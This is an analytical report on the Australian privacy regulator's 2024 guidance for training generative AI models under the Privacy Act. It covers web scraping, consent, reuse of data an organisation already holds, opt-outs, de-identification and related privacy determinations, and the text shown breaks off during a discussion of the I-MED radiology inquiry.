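# Australia's 2024 privacy guidance on training generative AI models

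## What the guidance is and the law it interprets

On 21 October 2024 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) published guidance on how the Privacy Act 1988 applies to organisations that use personal information to build generative AI models. The OAIC is Australia's federal regulator for privacy and freedom of information. The Privacy Act is the country's main statute on how government bodies and businesses handle information about people. The guidance sets out how the OAIC interprets the Act's existing, technology-neutral requirements and does not create new law.

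The OAIC wrote the guidance for "developers", a broad term that covers any organisation that designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications. Adapting includes fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, targeted dataset. A bank that licenses a finished model and fine-tunes it on its own customer queries is therefore a developer. The guidance also covers organisations that give personal information to someone else for training. Its main audience does not include builders of narrower, non-generative systems, though the OAIC told them that many of the same issues arise.

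The OAIC published a second guide the same day. Its media release for both, *New AI guidance makes privacy compliance easier for business*, described the second as help for businesses that use commercially available AI products. The guide is for "deployers", organisations that supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service. The OAIC advised them to check that a product suits its intended use before adopting it, and to keep personal information out of public chatbots. In one of the guide's examples, a training company asked a chatbot for fictional workplace hazards for a course at an Australian prison. One of the cases it returned was real and included the full names of the people involved. The bank above would need the first guide when it tunes the model and the second when the model starts answering customers.

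The OAIC first gave advice on AI and the Privacy Act a month before the two guides, according to *OAIC's Dual AI Guidelines Set New Standards for Privacy Protection in Australia*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. That advice appeared in a joint paper with other digital platform regulators on models that handle text, images and audio together.

### Who the Act covers

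The Act sets out 13 Australian Privacy Principles (APPs). They bind "APP entities", which are federal agencies, organisations with an annual turnover above $3 million, and some smaller organisations. Health service providers are covered regardless of turnover. The OAIC noted that the same is true of businesses that disclose personal information for a benefit, or that give a benefit in order to collect it from someone else.

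Oddly, an AI start-up under the threshold is probably covered by the Act if it buys a dataset of people's details, but may well not be if it scrapes the same details from the open web for free. Reform looks unlikely to close this gap soon. The government released draft amendments to the Act on 31 August 2026, but the law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted in *One giant leap* (2026) that they leave the small business exemption unchanged, although the government's own review had recommended removing or reforming it.

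The Act applies to foreign companies that have an "Australian link". A company incorporated in Australia has one automatically. Any other organisation has one if it carries on business in Australia, a phrase that the Act does not define. OAIC's *Chapter B Key concepts*, part of its general guidelines on the APPs, interprets the phrase using corporations and consumer law. The OAIC's test, taken from a 2022 Federal Court case involving Facebook, is to identify the transactions that make up or support the business, then ask whether those transactions, or ones ancillary to them, happen in Australia. A company whose business is providing digital platform services to Australians will generally meet this test. Once an organisation has the link, the Act also covers its conduct overseas, including training a model in a foreign data centre.

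### Personal and sensitive information

Personal information is information or an opinion about an identified individual, or about one who is reasonably identifiable. It clearly includes names and contact details. It may also include a detail that identifies nobody by itself, if somebody could reasonably link it to other information that makes the person identifiable. The OAIC therefore tells developers to look at a training dataset as a whole, including its metadata, labels and annotations. De-identified information is no longer about an identifiable person, so it falls outside the definition, but the OAIC warns that de-identification depends on context and may be hard to achieve.

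The definition applies whether or not the information is true, so false material generated by a model can be personal information if it is about someone identifiable. This includes hallucinations, which are false statements that a model generates because the words are statistically plausible, and deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, videos or recordings of real people. A chatbot that invents an illness for a named politician, for example, has produced health information about that politician. In the companion guide, the OAIC treats generating such material as a "collection" of personal information, so the duties that apply to collection apply here too. The Act can therefore also cover synthetic data that developers use for training.

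Sensitive information is a protected class of personal information that an organisation generally needs consent to collect. It includes health and genetic information, biometric templates, biometric information for automated identification, and information about matters such as racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. The OAIC reads the class broadly to include information that clearly implies one of these matters, so a photograph from which a viewer can infer race or a medical condition may be sensitive. Taken to its limit, this reading would cover most recognisable photographs of faces, so its scope depends heavily on how "clearly" is interpreted.

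The Attorney-General's Department's draft *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* would narrow what counts as collecting sensitive information. An organisation would not be treated as collecting it merely because someone could derive it from the data. The department's consultation paper, *Privacy Reform* (2026), gives the example of a halal meal order, which becomes information about religion only when the business uses it to work out the customer's beliefs. But the draft would also widen the definition of personal information, from information "about" a person to information that "relates to" one. An explanatory note adds that a person can be identifiable without a name if the data allows someone to single them out. Gilbert + Tobin thought the note much more significant than the change of wording, because it is hard to reconcile with how businesses now use de-identified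 data.

### The five principles and the meaning of consent

The guidance deals with five of the 13 principles:

- **APP 1** requires an organisation to have practices and systems that ensure it complies, and a clear, current privacy policy.
- **APP 3** allows it to collect only the personal information it reasonably needs, by lawful and fair means, from the individual directly where that is reasonable and practicable, and with consent if the information is sensitive (unless an exception applies).
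- **APP 5** requires reasonable steps to tell people about a collection at or before the time, or as soon as practicable afterwards.
- **APP 6** limits use and disclosure to the purpose for which the organisation collected the information, unless the person consents or an exception applies.
- **APP 10** requires reasonable steps to keep the information accurate, up to date and complete, and, when the organisation uses or discloses it, relevant.

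Consent appears in both APP 3 and APP 6. The Act defines it only as express or implied consent. The OAIC gives it four elements: the person is adequately informed before consenting, the consent is voluntary, it is current and specific, and the person has the capacity to understand and communicate it.

The first element is the hardest to meet in training, because people may struggle to understand what a developer will do with their data. The OAIC suggests explaining the model's purpose, the types of information that go into it, and how the developer uses that information at each stage. Consent must also be specific, so a customer who agreed to a company handling data "in accordance with the privacy policy" has not consented to model training. Silence in response to a proposal is generally not consent either, though implied consent remains possible in principle. The Future of Privacy Forum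 summarised the guidance as requiring express consent before a developer scrapes sensitive information, which is stricter than what the OAIC wrote.

The four elements of consent come from the regulator's guidelines. The draft Bill would put most of them into the statute by requiring consent to be voluntary, informed, current, specific and unambiguous, but it leaves out capacity. Gilbert + Tobin called the omission inexplicable and asked what it would mean for children and vulnerable people.

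### Legal status

Section 28 of the Act, in AustLII's *Privacy Act 1988* (AustLII is a free database of Australian law), empowers the Commissioner to make guidelines for avoiding acts that might interfere with people's privacy. It also provides that these guidelines are not a legislative instrument, meaning they do not have the force of law. According to OAIC's *Rules and guidelines*, the office can make or approve some binding rules, which generally go on a public register and before Parliament, and it issues non-binding guidelines to assist organisations. The general APP guidelines, which the AI guidance cites heavily in its footnotes, include a notice from the OAIC that they are neither binding nor legal advice.

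A developer can therefore breach only the Act, not the guidance, and a court may read the Act differently from the OAIC. But the OAIC, which wrote the guidance, also investigates complaints and issues determinations, which are formal decisions on whether an organisation broke the law. A developer who departs from the OAIC's reading will probably have to defend that choice to the OAIC first. At the launch, the OAIC said that it expected organisations to be cautious with AI and that it reserved the right to act against those that were not.

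The OAIC separates legal requirements from good practice. It uses "must" for what an APP entity has to do to comply, such as taking reasonable steps on accuracy. It presents best practice as a recommendation or suggestion, such as seeking contractual assurances from whoever supplies a dataset. Some of the most consequential advice falls between the two. The OAIC repeatedly urges developers to "err on the side of caution" and assume the Act applies wherever there is doubt, "to avoid regulatory risk". An organisation that ignores this advice and turns out to hold no personal information has not broken the law, but a cautious legal team will probably treat much of the advice as binding anyway.

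### No "legitimate interests" basis

Readers who know European law will look for a provision that is not there. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation needs a legal basis whenever it processes personal data. One of the available bases is "legitimate interests": the organisation may go ahead without consent if the processing is necessary for an interest of its own, or of a third party, and the individual's interests and rights do not override it. A developer can try to justify training on that footing. Stephanie Otorepec, a director at the OAIC, pointed out in a blog post on launch day that the Privacy Act has no such basis. Nor does it have a business improvement exception, meaning a rule that lets a company reuse customer data without consent to improve its products. (Singapore's law has one.)

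This absence makes Australian law stricter only in some respects. The Act does not require a legal basis to collect ordinary personal information, although the collection must be reasonably necessary, lawful and fair. The absence matters for sensitive information, where a developer without consent needs a specific exception, and for the reuse of data that an organisation already holds. For reuse, the main route without consent is the reasonable expectations exception in APP 6, which depends on what the individual would have expected, not on how much the company stands to gain from the model.

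The OAIC tried to limit the burden on companies that work across borders. Otorepec said the office had considered the UK Information Commissioner's Office's consultation series on generative AI, the "AI how-to sheets" of the French data protection authority (the CNIL), and the joint principles of Canada's privacy regulators for responsible generative AI. The OAIC aligned its advice with overseas work where it could, for example on accuracy and on what to tell individuals. It had less room to do this on the legal grounds for using data, because the guidance had to interpret the Act as it stood.

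In the OAIC's launch release, Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind called for the Act to be changed to give businesses a positive duty to handle personal information fairly and reasonably. The 2026 draft would create that duty, replacing APPs 3, 4 and 6 with a single test and a list of factors to consider. One factor is whether the impact on the individual is proportionate to the benefits, including benefits to the organisation. This would bring Australian law closer to European balancing than anything in the current Act does. The test would not be generous to developers, though, because the Attorney-General's Department says that handling is unlikely to be proportionate where it puts individuals at significant risk and the organisation is the main beneficiary.

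### Privacy by design and accuracy

The OAIC wants developers to deal with these questions before they assemble any data. "Privacy by design" means building privacy protections into a system's specifications from the start, and the OAIC ties it to the APP 1 duty to have compliant practices and systems. The main tool for this is the privacy impact assessment, a systematic study of how a project might affect people's privacy and how to reduce the harm. The risks to consider include biased outputs, re-identification of people in combined datasets, and attacks that make a model reproduce its training data.

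This method is hard to apply to general-purpose models because their developers may not know how customers will use them. The OAIC advises developers to start the assessment early with general risks and keep revising it. It also suggests that developers give downstream users any information or access they need to assess the risks of their own applications.

Accuracy is also part of the planning stage. Which steps are reasonable under APP 10 depends heavily on the model's purpose. A song generator, for example, poses less risk than a system that summarises insurance claims for assessors. The OAIC accepts that complete statistical accuracy may be unnecessary if the developer intends outputs as probabilistic guesses, not facts about people, and clearly communicates the model's limits. Reasonable steps include adding disclaimers, checking the training data, testing before release, and having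 a way to update the system when information proves wrong.

### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance covers planning a model and compiling its training data. It does not cover testing, deployment, or other areas of law that affect AI development. It also omits four principles that the OAIC calls relevant: APP 8 on sending personal information overseas, APP 11 on security and destruction, and APPs 12 and 13 on people's rights to see and correct information about them.

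The last two are a serious omission. A developer can delete a record from a dataset, but removing its influence from a trained model is much harder, and Otorepec acknowledged at the launch that "model unlearning" did not yet appear to be a robust solution. The OAIC says, under APP 1, that a developer's privacy policy should generally explain how access and correction will work for both the dataset and the model, but the guidance does not tell developers how to carry them out.

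## Training on data taken from the web or from third parties

The OAIC's guidance gives an example of scraping, the automated extraction of data from websites. A developer collects public profile pictures from a social media site. The pictures are clear enough for a viewer to recognise the people in them and infer their race or a medical condition. The OAIC concludes that the developer needs consent unless an exception applies. The developer must also pass the other tests in APP 3, the principle on collection.

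### Necessity and direct collection

Under APP 3.2, the developer may collect only the personal information that is reasonably necessary for its functions or activities, so it has to decide what the model is for before it starts collecting. The purpose must be current, so the developer cannot collect images of faces for an undefined future product. It then has to consider whether it could train the model with less personal information, or none. For a model that drafts reports on brain scans, the OAIC accepts that training will probably require scans and the matching medical reports, but asks whether the developer could remove details that identify the patient.

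The Privacy Commissioner has since explained the test at length in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into IRE Pty Ltd (Privacy)* (Kind, 2026), a ruling on 2Apply, an online form that real estate agents use to take rental applications. The same principle applied, although the case did not involve scraping or AI training. Information is reasonably necessary if a reasonable, properly informed person would agree that collecting it is necessary, not just helpful or convenient. The company argued that collecting details such as citizenship status and bankruptcy helped it improve its service. Kind called this circular and said the company could use technical metrics or usability testing instead. She also refused to define the purpose broadly as providing a service, because that would give the company wide discretion over what it collected. A developer whose stated purpose is "training our models"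 is open to the same objection.

Kind treated data minimisation, the practice of collecting as little as possible, as implicit in APP 3.2. The guidance suggests that developers exclude certain websites or categories of data, limit the time period, keep annotations to what the model needs, and filter out personal information before training. It suggests excluding public social media profiles, among other sources. That exclusion would rule out the profile-picture project. The OAIC cites research showing that filters can catch well-defined items such as government identifiers, but may miss a message that reveals something sensitive in ordinary prose.

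The developer must also collect information directly from the individual unless that is unreasonable or impracticable. Scraping is never direct collection, so it must fall within this exception. A developer that wants photos of ten million people's faces can plausibly argue that it cannot ask everyone, but one that wants five thousand could probably recruit volunteers. The guidance does not give a threshold for when direct collection becomes unreasonable or impracticable.

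### When scraping is unfair

APP 3.5 requires lawful and fair means. A collection is unlawful if, for example, it breaches legislation or a court order, or amounts to a civil wrong. Fairness is a looser idea. Intimidation, deception and unreasonable intrusion are unfair, and collecting information without the person's knowledge generally is as well. The OAIC regards scraping a dataset as generally covert, because it is so hard to tell people about it. Whether it is also unfair depends on circumstances such as these six:

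- what the individual would reasonably expect
- how sensitive the information is
- the purpose of the collection, including how the developer intends the model to operate
- the risk that the collection will harm people
- whether the person whom the information is about intentionally made it public, as opposed to someone else posting it
- what the developer will do to prevent privacy impacts, such as deleting or de-identifying data or giving people control over its use.

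The OAIC does not say how to weigh these factors. In the profile-picture case, people's expectations and the sensitivity of the information count against the developer. Most people chose to publish their own picture, which helps the developer's case, but a child in a parent's photo did not choose to be there. The risk of harm depends on the model, and is higher for one that can reproduce a recognisable face than for one that learns to sharpen blurry images.

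The guidance cites two decisions on this question. The older one concerns Clearview AI, an American company that scraped more than three billion images from social media and other public websites and let police search them by face. According to the OAIC's *Clearview AI breached Australians' privacy* (2021), Angelene Falk, the Commissioner at the time, called the covert collection "unreasonably intrusive and unfair", partly because social media users did not expect a company to turn their photos into biometric templates. Falk also found breaches of the rules on consent, notice, accuracy and compliance systems, and ordered Clearview to destroy the images and templates it had collected from Australia.

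Clearview asked the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review the decision, and the tribunal did not uphold the fairness finding. In May 2023 it found that Clearview had collected sensitive information without consent and lacked adequate compliance systems. According to Lander & Rogers' *Case study*, the tribunal was satisfied that Clearview had breached no other principle. The law firm DLA Piper also reported that the tribunal did not uphold the findings on unfair means and notice, and the headline of Practical Law's *AAT finds Clearview, AI Inc bound by Privacy Act* (2023) described the scraping as "not considered unfair".

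Clearview withdrew its application in August 2023, before the tribunal could make final orders, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Folder*, a set of briefing notes from late 2025. So the tribunal never formally replaced the 2021 determination. A year later Kind decided against spending more resources on Clearview, but she called its practices "troubling" and increasingly common because of generative AI, and promised the guidance for developers. That guidance cites the 2021 determination on fairness without mentioning that the tribunal had disagreed. The omission is a weakness, because Clearview's data resembles the profile pictures much more closely than the data in any later case does.

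The other decision in the guidance, from 2024, has fared better on review. Court Data Australia copied court lists into a database that anyone could search by name. The Commissioner found that it had collected one complainant's information unfairly. The company had broken the court portal's conditions of use, and the complainant neither knew about the collection nor could reasonably have expected it. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the tribunal that heard the Clearview case, affirmed the decision in May 2025. Lawyerly's *Public court lists not 'free for all', tribunal says* reported that the company had failed to remove a litigant's name after the charges against her were dropped.

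In November 2024, a month after the guidance came out, Kind ruled against Property Lovers and a related company, DG Institute, which both sold courses on property investment. They gave paying students lists of owners who might sell cheaply because of divorce, bankruptcy or a death, using court lists, funeral notices and property databases. They removed some owners' names "for privacy", but taught students how to identify the owners anyway. According to the OAIC's *Grubisa companies interfered with Australians' privacy by scraping data*, this was found unfair because the companies had broken the terms of the sites they used, and because the people on the lists were vulnerable, didn't know about the collection and couldn't have expected it.

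According to Mallesons' *Privacy Law Annual Update 2025* (2025), Kind reasoned that the Clearview tribunal's view did not apply because the people in Clearview's database had voluntarily put their information on public websites, while people in court lists have no control over publication. If that distinction holds, the profile-picture developer may well be acting fairly when it covertly scrapes pictures that people chose to post, even though the OAIC warns that those people may not expect a developer to train on them.

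The six factors do not include a website's terms of use, but breaching those terms counted against the scraper in both the Court Data and Property Lovers cases. A developer that scrapes a social network in breach of its terms is therefore probably in a weaker position than the guidance suggests.

Collecting information openly can still be unfair, as the 2Apply case shows. Renters filled in the form themselves, but Kind found the collection unfair because they had little choice, the form asked for too much information, and its wording pressured them to provide it. She added that excessive collection is arguably an unreasonable intrusion in itself. Scraping more data than needed may therefore fail the fairness test as well as the necessity test.

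### Sensitive information in photographs

Collecting sensitive information requires consent, even if the collection is fair. A photograph can be sensitive because of what it implies about the person, or because the collector will use it for automated identification. An annotator who tags a picture with the subject's race or disability also creates sensitive information.

The Clearview tribunal held that face images became sensitive once Clearview used them for biometric identification (Kneller, Lynch and Pace, 2023, *The decision is clear*). A developer training an image generator does not normally use images this way. The OAIC's profile-picture example therefore depends entirely on what a viewer could infer from the picture, and the tribunal's decision offers little support for relying on such inferences. The 2026 draft Bill's narrower rule on inferred information would also remove much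 of the basis for the example.

For now, a developer that accepts the OAIC's reading needs consent, and it cannot infer consent from a person's silence. The OAIC rejects the argument that a website agrees to scraping by leaving its pages open to scrapers. Implied consent has to come from the individual's circumstances, and the website's operator decides whether to block scrapers. A person shown in a photo may not even have uploaded it. DLA Piper noted that the OAIC and its overseas counterparts have said in joint statements that website operators must protect personal information on their sites from unlawful scraping.

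The law firm Sparke Helmore argued that the size and speed of AI-driven scraping make proper consent "nearly impossible", and that people cannot effectively withdraw consent once a developer has aggregated their data. The exceptions to the consent requirement are unlikely to help either. They cover situations such as threats to life or public safety. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, noted that Falk found these exceptions did not apply even to Clearview, whose users were police.

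Without consent or an exception, the developer must delete the sensitive information from the dataset. The same generally applies if it collected the information by accident. A developer that plans to clean the data later is still subject to the rules, because it will already have collected the information. Deleting the information probably limits a breach without undoing it. In the profile-picture example, deletion would also leave the developer with very few pictures, because it would have to remove every one that clearly implies race or a medical condition.

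### Notice to people the developer cannot contact

APP 5 requires developers to take reasonable steps to tell people about the collection of their personal information, even when they have no relationship with those people and no contact details for them. If individual notice is impracticable, the OAIC suggests publishing and promoting a general notice on the developer's website. The notice should describe the categories of personal information, the kinds of websites scraped and, if possible, their domain names and URLs. A line in the privacy policy is generally not enough. The OAIC also considers it good practice to leave a reasonable amount of time between giving notice and training the model.

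A notice on a developer's website is a weak protection, because few people will look for one from a company they have never heard of. A list of domains would at least let journalists and researchers check which sites the developer used. The gap before training only helps if people can act during it, and the guidance treats giving people control as a factor in fairness, not a firm requirement.

In the Court Data case, the company breached APP 5 partly because it had not published even a general notice. The companies in the Property Lovers case had to do more because, as Mallesons reported, Kind thought it reasonable and practicable to notify people once the companies had compiled enough information to identify them. On this reasoning, a developer with unlinked text can probably rely on a public notice, but one that scrapes profile pictures along with account names may find it harder to argue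 that it could not contact anyone.

### Datasets compiled by someone else

Many developers don't scrape the web themselves but license datasets from data brokers, use university collections, or download free archives such as Common Crawl, a large public set of crawled web pages. The OAIC generally treats obtaining such a dataset as a new collection by the developer, who has to pass the same tests. If a dataset is only a list of links, a developer that follows them and downloads the content is scraping.

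The developer's collection is more likely to be fair if the original collector told people that it would pass their information to others for AI training. If the original collector obtained valid consent on the developer's behalf, the developer may be able to keep sensitive information that it would otherwise have to delete. The OAIC recommends that developers ask where the data came from, request copies of the notices that people received, and add a contract term that the collection and disclosure comply with the Act. If the Act does not bind the supplier, the term should be that the collection and disclosure would comply if it did.

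Mallesons concluded from a 2025 determination that a contract may not be enough. In that case, which arose under the Consumer Data Right, a separate scheme for sharing consumer data, the Commissioner held a bank responsible for its software provider's mistake despite a contract meant to shift liability. Developers who use Common Crawl usually have no contract to negotiate. The OAIC tells them to study how the dataset was made and says that, before using it, they may have to delete sensitive information and delete or de-identify other personal information. For an archive of billions of pages, they would have to use automated filtering, which has the gaps described above.

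Using an archive may also affect whether the Act applies. The Clearview tribunal held that Clearview carried on business in Australia because its crawler repeatedly fetched images from Australian servers. Kneller and colleagues noted that collecting Australians' images from servers overseas did not count as carrying on business in Australia. A foreign developer with no other Australian business might therefore fall under the Act if it crawls Australian sites directly, but not if it downloads the same pages from an archive hosted abroad.

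A business may also fall outside the Act if the data it buys is not personal information. The OAIC investigated Property Lovers again over fastproperty.ai, a property search platform with a map of "potentially motivated" sellers. The company conceded that it had used scraped court lists for the map until November 2024. After that it used a research firm's report on property listings, with addresses, prices and headings such as "Motivated Vendor". The OAIC found that the report contained information about properties and transactions, not people, even though a land title search might identify the owner. It closed the case without finding a breach. Maguire (2026), in *Australian property tech firm cleared by privacy watchdog, but concerns remain*, reported that the OAIC referred some of the conduct to the consumer regulator. The result might be different under the draft Bill, which would cover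 information that "relates to" a person.

### Accuracy

Even after lawfully collecting its data, a developer must take reasonable steps under APP 10 to keep personal information accurate. Web data makes this difficult because it contains errors and biases that a model can repeat and amplify. The model also adds new errors, since a statistically likely sentence about someone may be false. The OAIC gave the example of a chatbot miscounting the letter "b" in "banana", partly because models process text in chunks instead of letters. The example is dated, but the risk remains. Models also become outdated after their training data ends, and errors can build up when developers train new models on the output of old ones.

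In the OAIC's song generator example, a wrong fact about someone usually does little harm, so it may be enough to label songs as AI-generated and give people a way to report problems. But if the insurance-claims tool gets the date of an injury wrong, an assessor relying on the summary may reject a valid claim. The OAIC expects more extensive safeguards for such uses. Its suggestions include letting the system consult a reliable database, restricting what users can ask, and filtering outputs. The developer of the claims tool would probably also need to test its summaries against the original files.

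The OAIC also wants disclaimers to state the model's limits, including the date its training data ends, and to warn users when a use needs extra safeguards, such as a decision with legal consequences for someone. A good disclaimer may stop an assessor from trusting a summary blindly, but it does not correct the summary, and the person the summary misdescribes will probably never see the disclaimer.

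The decided cases suggest that disclaimers also have legal limits. The declarations against Court Data, which the OAIC reproduces in its briefing notes, criticised the company both for not stating the limits of its data clearly and for inviting users to draw adverse inferences from it. A disclaimer alone would probably not have fixed the second problem. Property Lovers and DG Institute relied on what Mallesons described as "educated guesses" about people, and gave them to students without checking them. The OAIC's allowance for probabilistic guesses is unlikely to help a developer that markets its model as a source of facts about people.

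The accuracy duty is hardest to apply to general-purpose models because it depends on the intended use, and these models have thousands of uses, which may include both writing songs and summarising claims. Nobody can check every statement about a person in a web-scale dataset. The guidance suggests steps to ensure that training data is "accurate, factual and up-to-date", which, read literally, would rule out old newspapers and much of the web. The OAIC qualifies this by referring to the purpose of training, but developers can infer very little from a general purpose about how accurate the data needs to be.

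The duty of accuracy is workable if it requires developers to choose better sources, test the model, be open about its limits and fix errors that people report, but not if it requires them to verify the training data. Even fixing reported errors is difficult without reliable unlearning, so developers may have to block the false output instead. Businesses that fine-tune or deploy a model for a particular task are much better placed to comply, because they know what the output is for and can test it against real cases.

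## Training on data an organisation already holds

Many organisations already hold useful data, so they have no need to scrape the web. A bank may have years of customer queries, and a radiology company may have millions of scans. Collecting this information lawfully does not entitle them to train a model on it. APP 6 limits what they do with it afterwards, whether they train the model themselves (a use) or give the data to a developer (a disclosure).

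### How APP 6 works

APP 6 covers personal information that an organisation "holds", meaning information in a record that the organisation possesses or controls. Public posts on a social network may be covered too, because the OAIC says that a website is not exempt as a "generally available publication" just because anybody can open it.

The organisation then has to identify its primary purpose, the specific function or activity for which it collected the information. The OAIC interprets this narrowly. A social network's primary purpose for collecting posts is to run the network, even if it planned other uses from the start. Training is therefore usually a secondary purpose, unless the organisation collected the data to train a model. A&O Shearman's *Australian Information Commissioner publishes new guidance on privacy considerations when using AI* distinguishes training from using AI as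 a tool for the original purpose, such as answering a customer's question.

An organisation needs consent or an exception to use personal information for a secondary purpose. Some exceptions cover special situations, such as a use that another law requires. The most important one for training is the reasonable expectations exception. It applies if the individual would reasonably expect the secondary use and the secondary purpose is related to the primary one. For sensitive information, the two purposes must be directly related.

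Under *Australian Privacy Principle 6* (2019), part of the OAIC's general guidelines, expectations are those of a properly informed reasonable person, and the organisation must be able to justify its conduct. People may also expect an organisation to use only some of their information. For example, a customer might expect a bank to learn from old complaints but not to leave home addresses in the training data.

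A related purpose needs more than a tenuous link to the original one, and a directly related purpose must be closely associated with it. As an example of a directly related purpose, the OAIC describes a health provider who cannot treat a patient and tells another provider at the same clinic that the patient needs care. Training a commercial model is much less closely connected to patient care. Even for ordinary personal information, the OAIC thinks the link will be hard to establish if a company trains a model on data from its service and sells the model elsewhere instead of using it to improve the service.

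### Why a later privacy policy is generally not enough

The OAIC gives most weight to what people expected when the organisation collected their information, because that is when the primary purpose is set. It considers whether the organisation's collection notice or privacy policy mentioned AI training at the time, and whether training was already a well-understood internal business practice. Expectations can change later, but a new policy or notice alone will generally not change them for information already collected for another purpose.

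This is sensible, since people reading a new policy today cannot reconsider what they handed over years ago. A company that starts giving clear notice now may be able to train on new data but not on its archive, so it needs to know when it collected each record. The notice has to mention training AI models explicitly, because the OAIC considers "research" too vague.

The OAIC's reasoning is weaker where it treats community concern about AI as a reason to doubt that people expect their data to be used for training. People may be concerned because they expect it. Someone who joined a social network in 2026 probably has a much better idea of what the company might do with their posts than someone who joined in 2010, and may dislike it more.

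### Three examples

In the OAIC's first example, a social media company has collected posts since 2010 to operate its service. In 2024 it updates its privacy policy, then uses the whole archive to train a language model that it plans to license to others. The OAIC says APP 6 would not permit this if the link to the original purpose is too tenuous and users would not have expected it. The company could consider de-identifying the posts or seeking consent.

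The second company runs a public chatbot and wants to train future versions on users' prompts and the chatbot's responses. It tells users this in a sentence above the input box and gives more detail in its privacy policy. The OAIC concludes that this use is likely within users' reasonable expectations. Users know about the training before they type anything, and it improves the service they are using.

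That conclusion is too simple for some prompts. If a user describes their own illness, the company has to meet the stricter "directly related" test. A user may also describe the illness of their mother, who has never seen the sentence above the box. The OAIC's example covers neither situation.

The third example is a bank that wants a developer to fine-tune a model on past customer queries for a customer chatbot. The bank should first consider de-identifying the queries. If it cannot, it tells current and former customers about the plan and gives them a way to opt out. It also updates its privacy policy and collection notice, and agrees safeguards with the developer, such as filters to keep personal information out of the chatbot's answers.

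The bank is in a much weaker position than the chatbot company because its customers knew nothing about AI training when they wrote in. But unlike the social network, it wants to use the data for much the same purpose as it collected it, which was to answer customers. It also contacts people and lets them refuse. The OAIC says the bank takes these steps "to comply with APP 6", but does not say whether they amount to consent or satisfy the exception.

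### Can an opt-out replace consent?

APP 6 contains no exception for people who fail to opt out. The Act uses opt-outs elsewhere, such as in its direct marketing rules, which Mallesons described as requiring a simple opt-out mechanism. The OAIC nevertheless offers an opt-out as a remedy when an organisation cannot clearly show that training was expected and related to the original purpose.

The OAIC's training guidance is inconsistent about whether an organisation that offers an opt-out also needs consent. In the top five takeaways and practical steps, the OAIC tells organisations to seek consent "and/or" offer a meaningful and informed opt-out. It repeats this in its companion guide for deployers, *Guidance on privacy and the use of commercially available AI products*. Under this wording, an organisation could apparently train on the data of anyone who was offered an opt-out and didn't use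 it. But in the training guidance's quick reference guide and its practical tips on reuse, the OAIC says "and", which makes the opt-out an extra protection for people who have consented.

Lawyers have interpreted the advice differently. In *OAIC privacy guidance for AI developers*, Read, Evans and colleagues (2025) took it to require developers to offer an opt-out when they can establish neither consent nor reasonable expectations. They also warned that retroactive consent for historical data may be impossible to obtain. A&O Shearman, writing about the companion guide, described best practice as explicit consent, including an ability to opt out.

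An opt-out might count as implied consent, but the OAIC generally does not accept silence as consent. In OAIC's *Key concepts* (2022), the office says that inferring consent from a failure to opt out is appropriate only in limited circumstances, because the person's intention may be ambiguous. The organisation's case is stronger if:

- it presented the option prominently and did not bundle it with other purposes
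- the person probably received and read the information, including what would follow from not opting out
- opting out was easy, and failing to do so had no serious consequences
- someone who opts out late will, as far as practicable, end up in the same position as if they had done so earlier.

Training is unlikely to satisfy the last point, because methods for making a trained model forget particular data are unreliable. A bank's email to former customers would probably not satisfy the second, as many will never see it. The OAIC says organisations should generally seek express consent for sensitive information anyway. The draft Bill's requirement that consent be unambiguous would make it even harder to treat silence as consent.

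The best reading is that an opt-out helps to shape what customers expect. A customer has more reason to expect the training if the bank tells them directly and gives them time and an easy way to refuse than if it quietly edits its privacy policy. This reading would explain the bank example without treating silence as consent.

An opt-out only helps with the first part of the exception, what people reasonably expect, and it is doubtful whether it can change the expectations of people who never learn about it. It cannot make licensing a general-purpose model to other companies a purpose related to running a social network. The OAIC also suggests that the social media company could "seek consent" by informing users and giving them an easy way, and enough time, to remove their posts. This is effectively an opt-out, and it is hard to reconcile with the OAIC's position on silence. The OAIC recommends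 opt-outs "to avoid regulatory risk", which suggests that it is less likely to pursue an organisation that offers a good one, but a court would still have to find consent or an exception.

### De-identification

If an organisation successfully de-identifies its data, APP 6 no longer applies to the result. This generally means removing direct identifiers, such as names and dates of birth, then removing or altering anything else that could identify someone, such as a rare characteristic or an unusual combination of ordinary ones. Under the OAIC's test, the risk of re-identification must be very low in the context in which the organisation releases the data, but it need not be zero. The test considers the cost, difficulty, practicality and likelihood of identifying someone.

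Whether data has been de-identified is a matter of judgement under Australian law. American health privacy law allows two methods. One also relies on judgement, with an expert determining that the risk of re-identification is "very small". The other requires organisations to remove 18 categories of identifiers, which Mallesons noted is clearer but can strip out clinical information that a model needs. European law is stricter, because data remains personal if an organisation has only replaced the identifiers with pseudonyms and someone can still re-link it. Most health datasets used for training therefore remain regulated there.

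The social media company would find de-identification difficult, because anyone could paste a sentence from a public post into a search engine and find its author. Health data is also hard to de-identify, because age, sex, diagnosis and images may together identify a patient, especially one with a rare condition. Mallesons cited the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who re-identified hospital records in Massachusetts by linking them with public voter data. *De-identified data and AI*, by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, cited a 2015 MIT study of credit card records for 1.1 million people, in which four fairly vague pieces of information were enough to identify 90% of them.

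### The I-MED inquiry

I-MED Radiology Network is Australia's largest diagnostic imaging company, with 250 clinics and more than six million procedures a year. It and the healthcare AI company Harrison.ai set up a joint venture, Annalise.ai, to build software that helps radiologists read scans. In September 2024 the news site Crikey reported that I-MED had provided patients' scans to train the software, apparently without their consent. The OAIC began preliminary inquiries within days. The software was diagnostic, not generative, and I-MED had shared the data years before the guidance came out, but the same principles applied.

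The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates medical device software, but therapeutic goods legislation had no requirements on how developers source data, according to the TGA's *Unauthorised use of patient information to train artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a ministerial brief from November 2024. The legislation left that to privacy law and clinical practice.

I-MED's position under APP 6 looked difficult. In *An imaging company gave its patients’ X-rays and CT scans*, Carter and Prictor (2024) thought that the images were probably sensitive information, that patients did not seem to have consented, and that relying on their reasonable expectations would be "a stretch". I-MED's privacy policy mentioned sharing data with "research bodies as authorised by Australian law", the kind of wording the OAIC describes as too vague in its guidance. The remaining option was an exception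 for research relevant to public health or safety where obtaining consent is impracticable.

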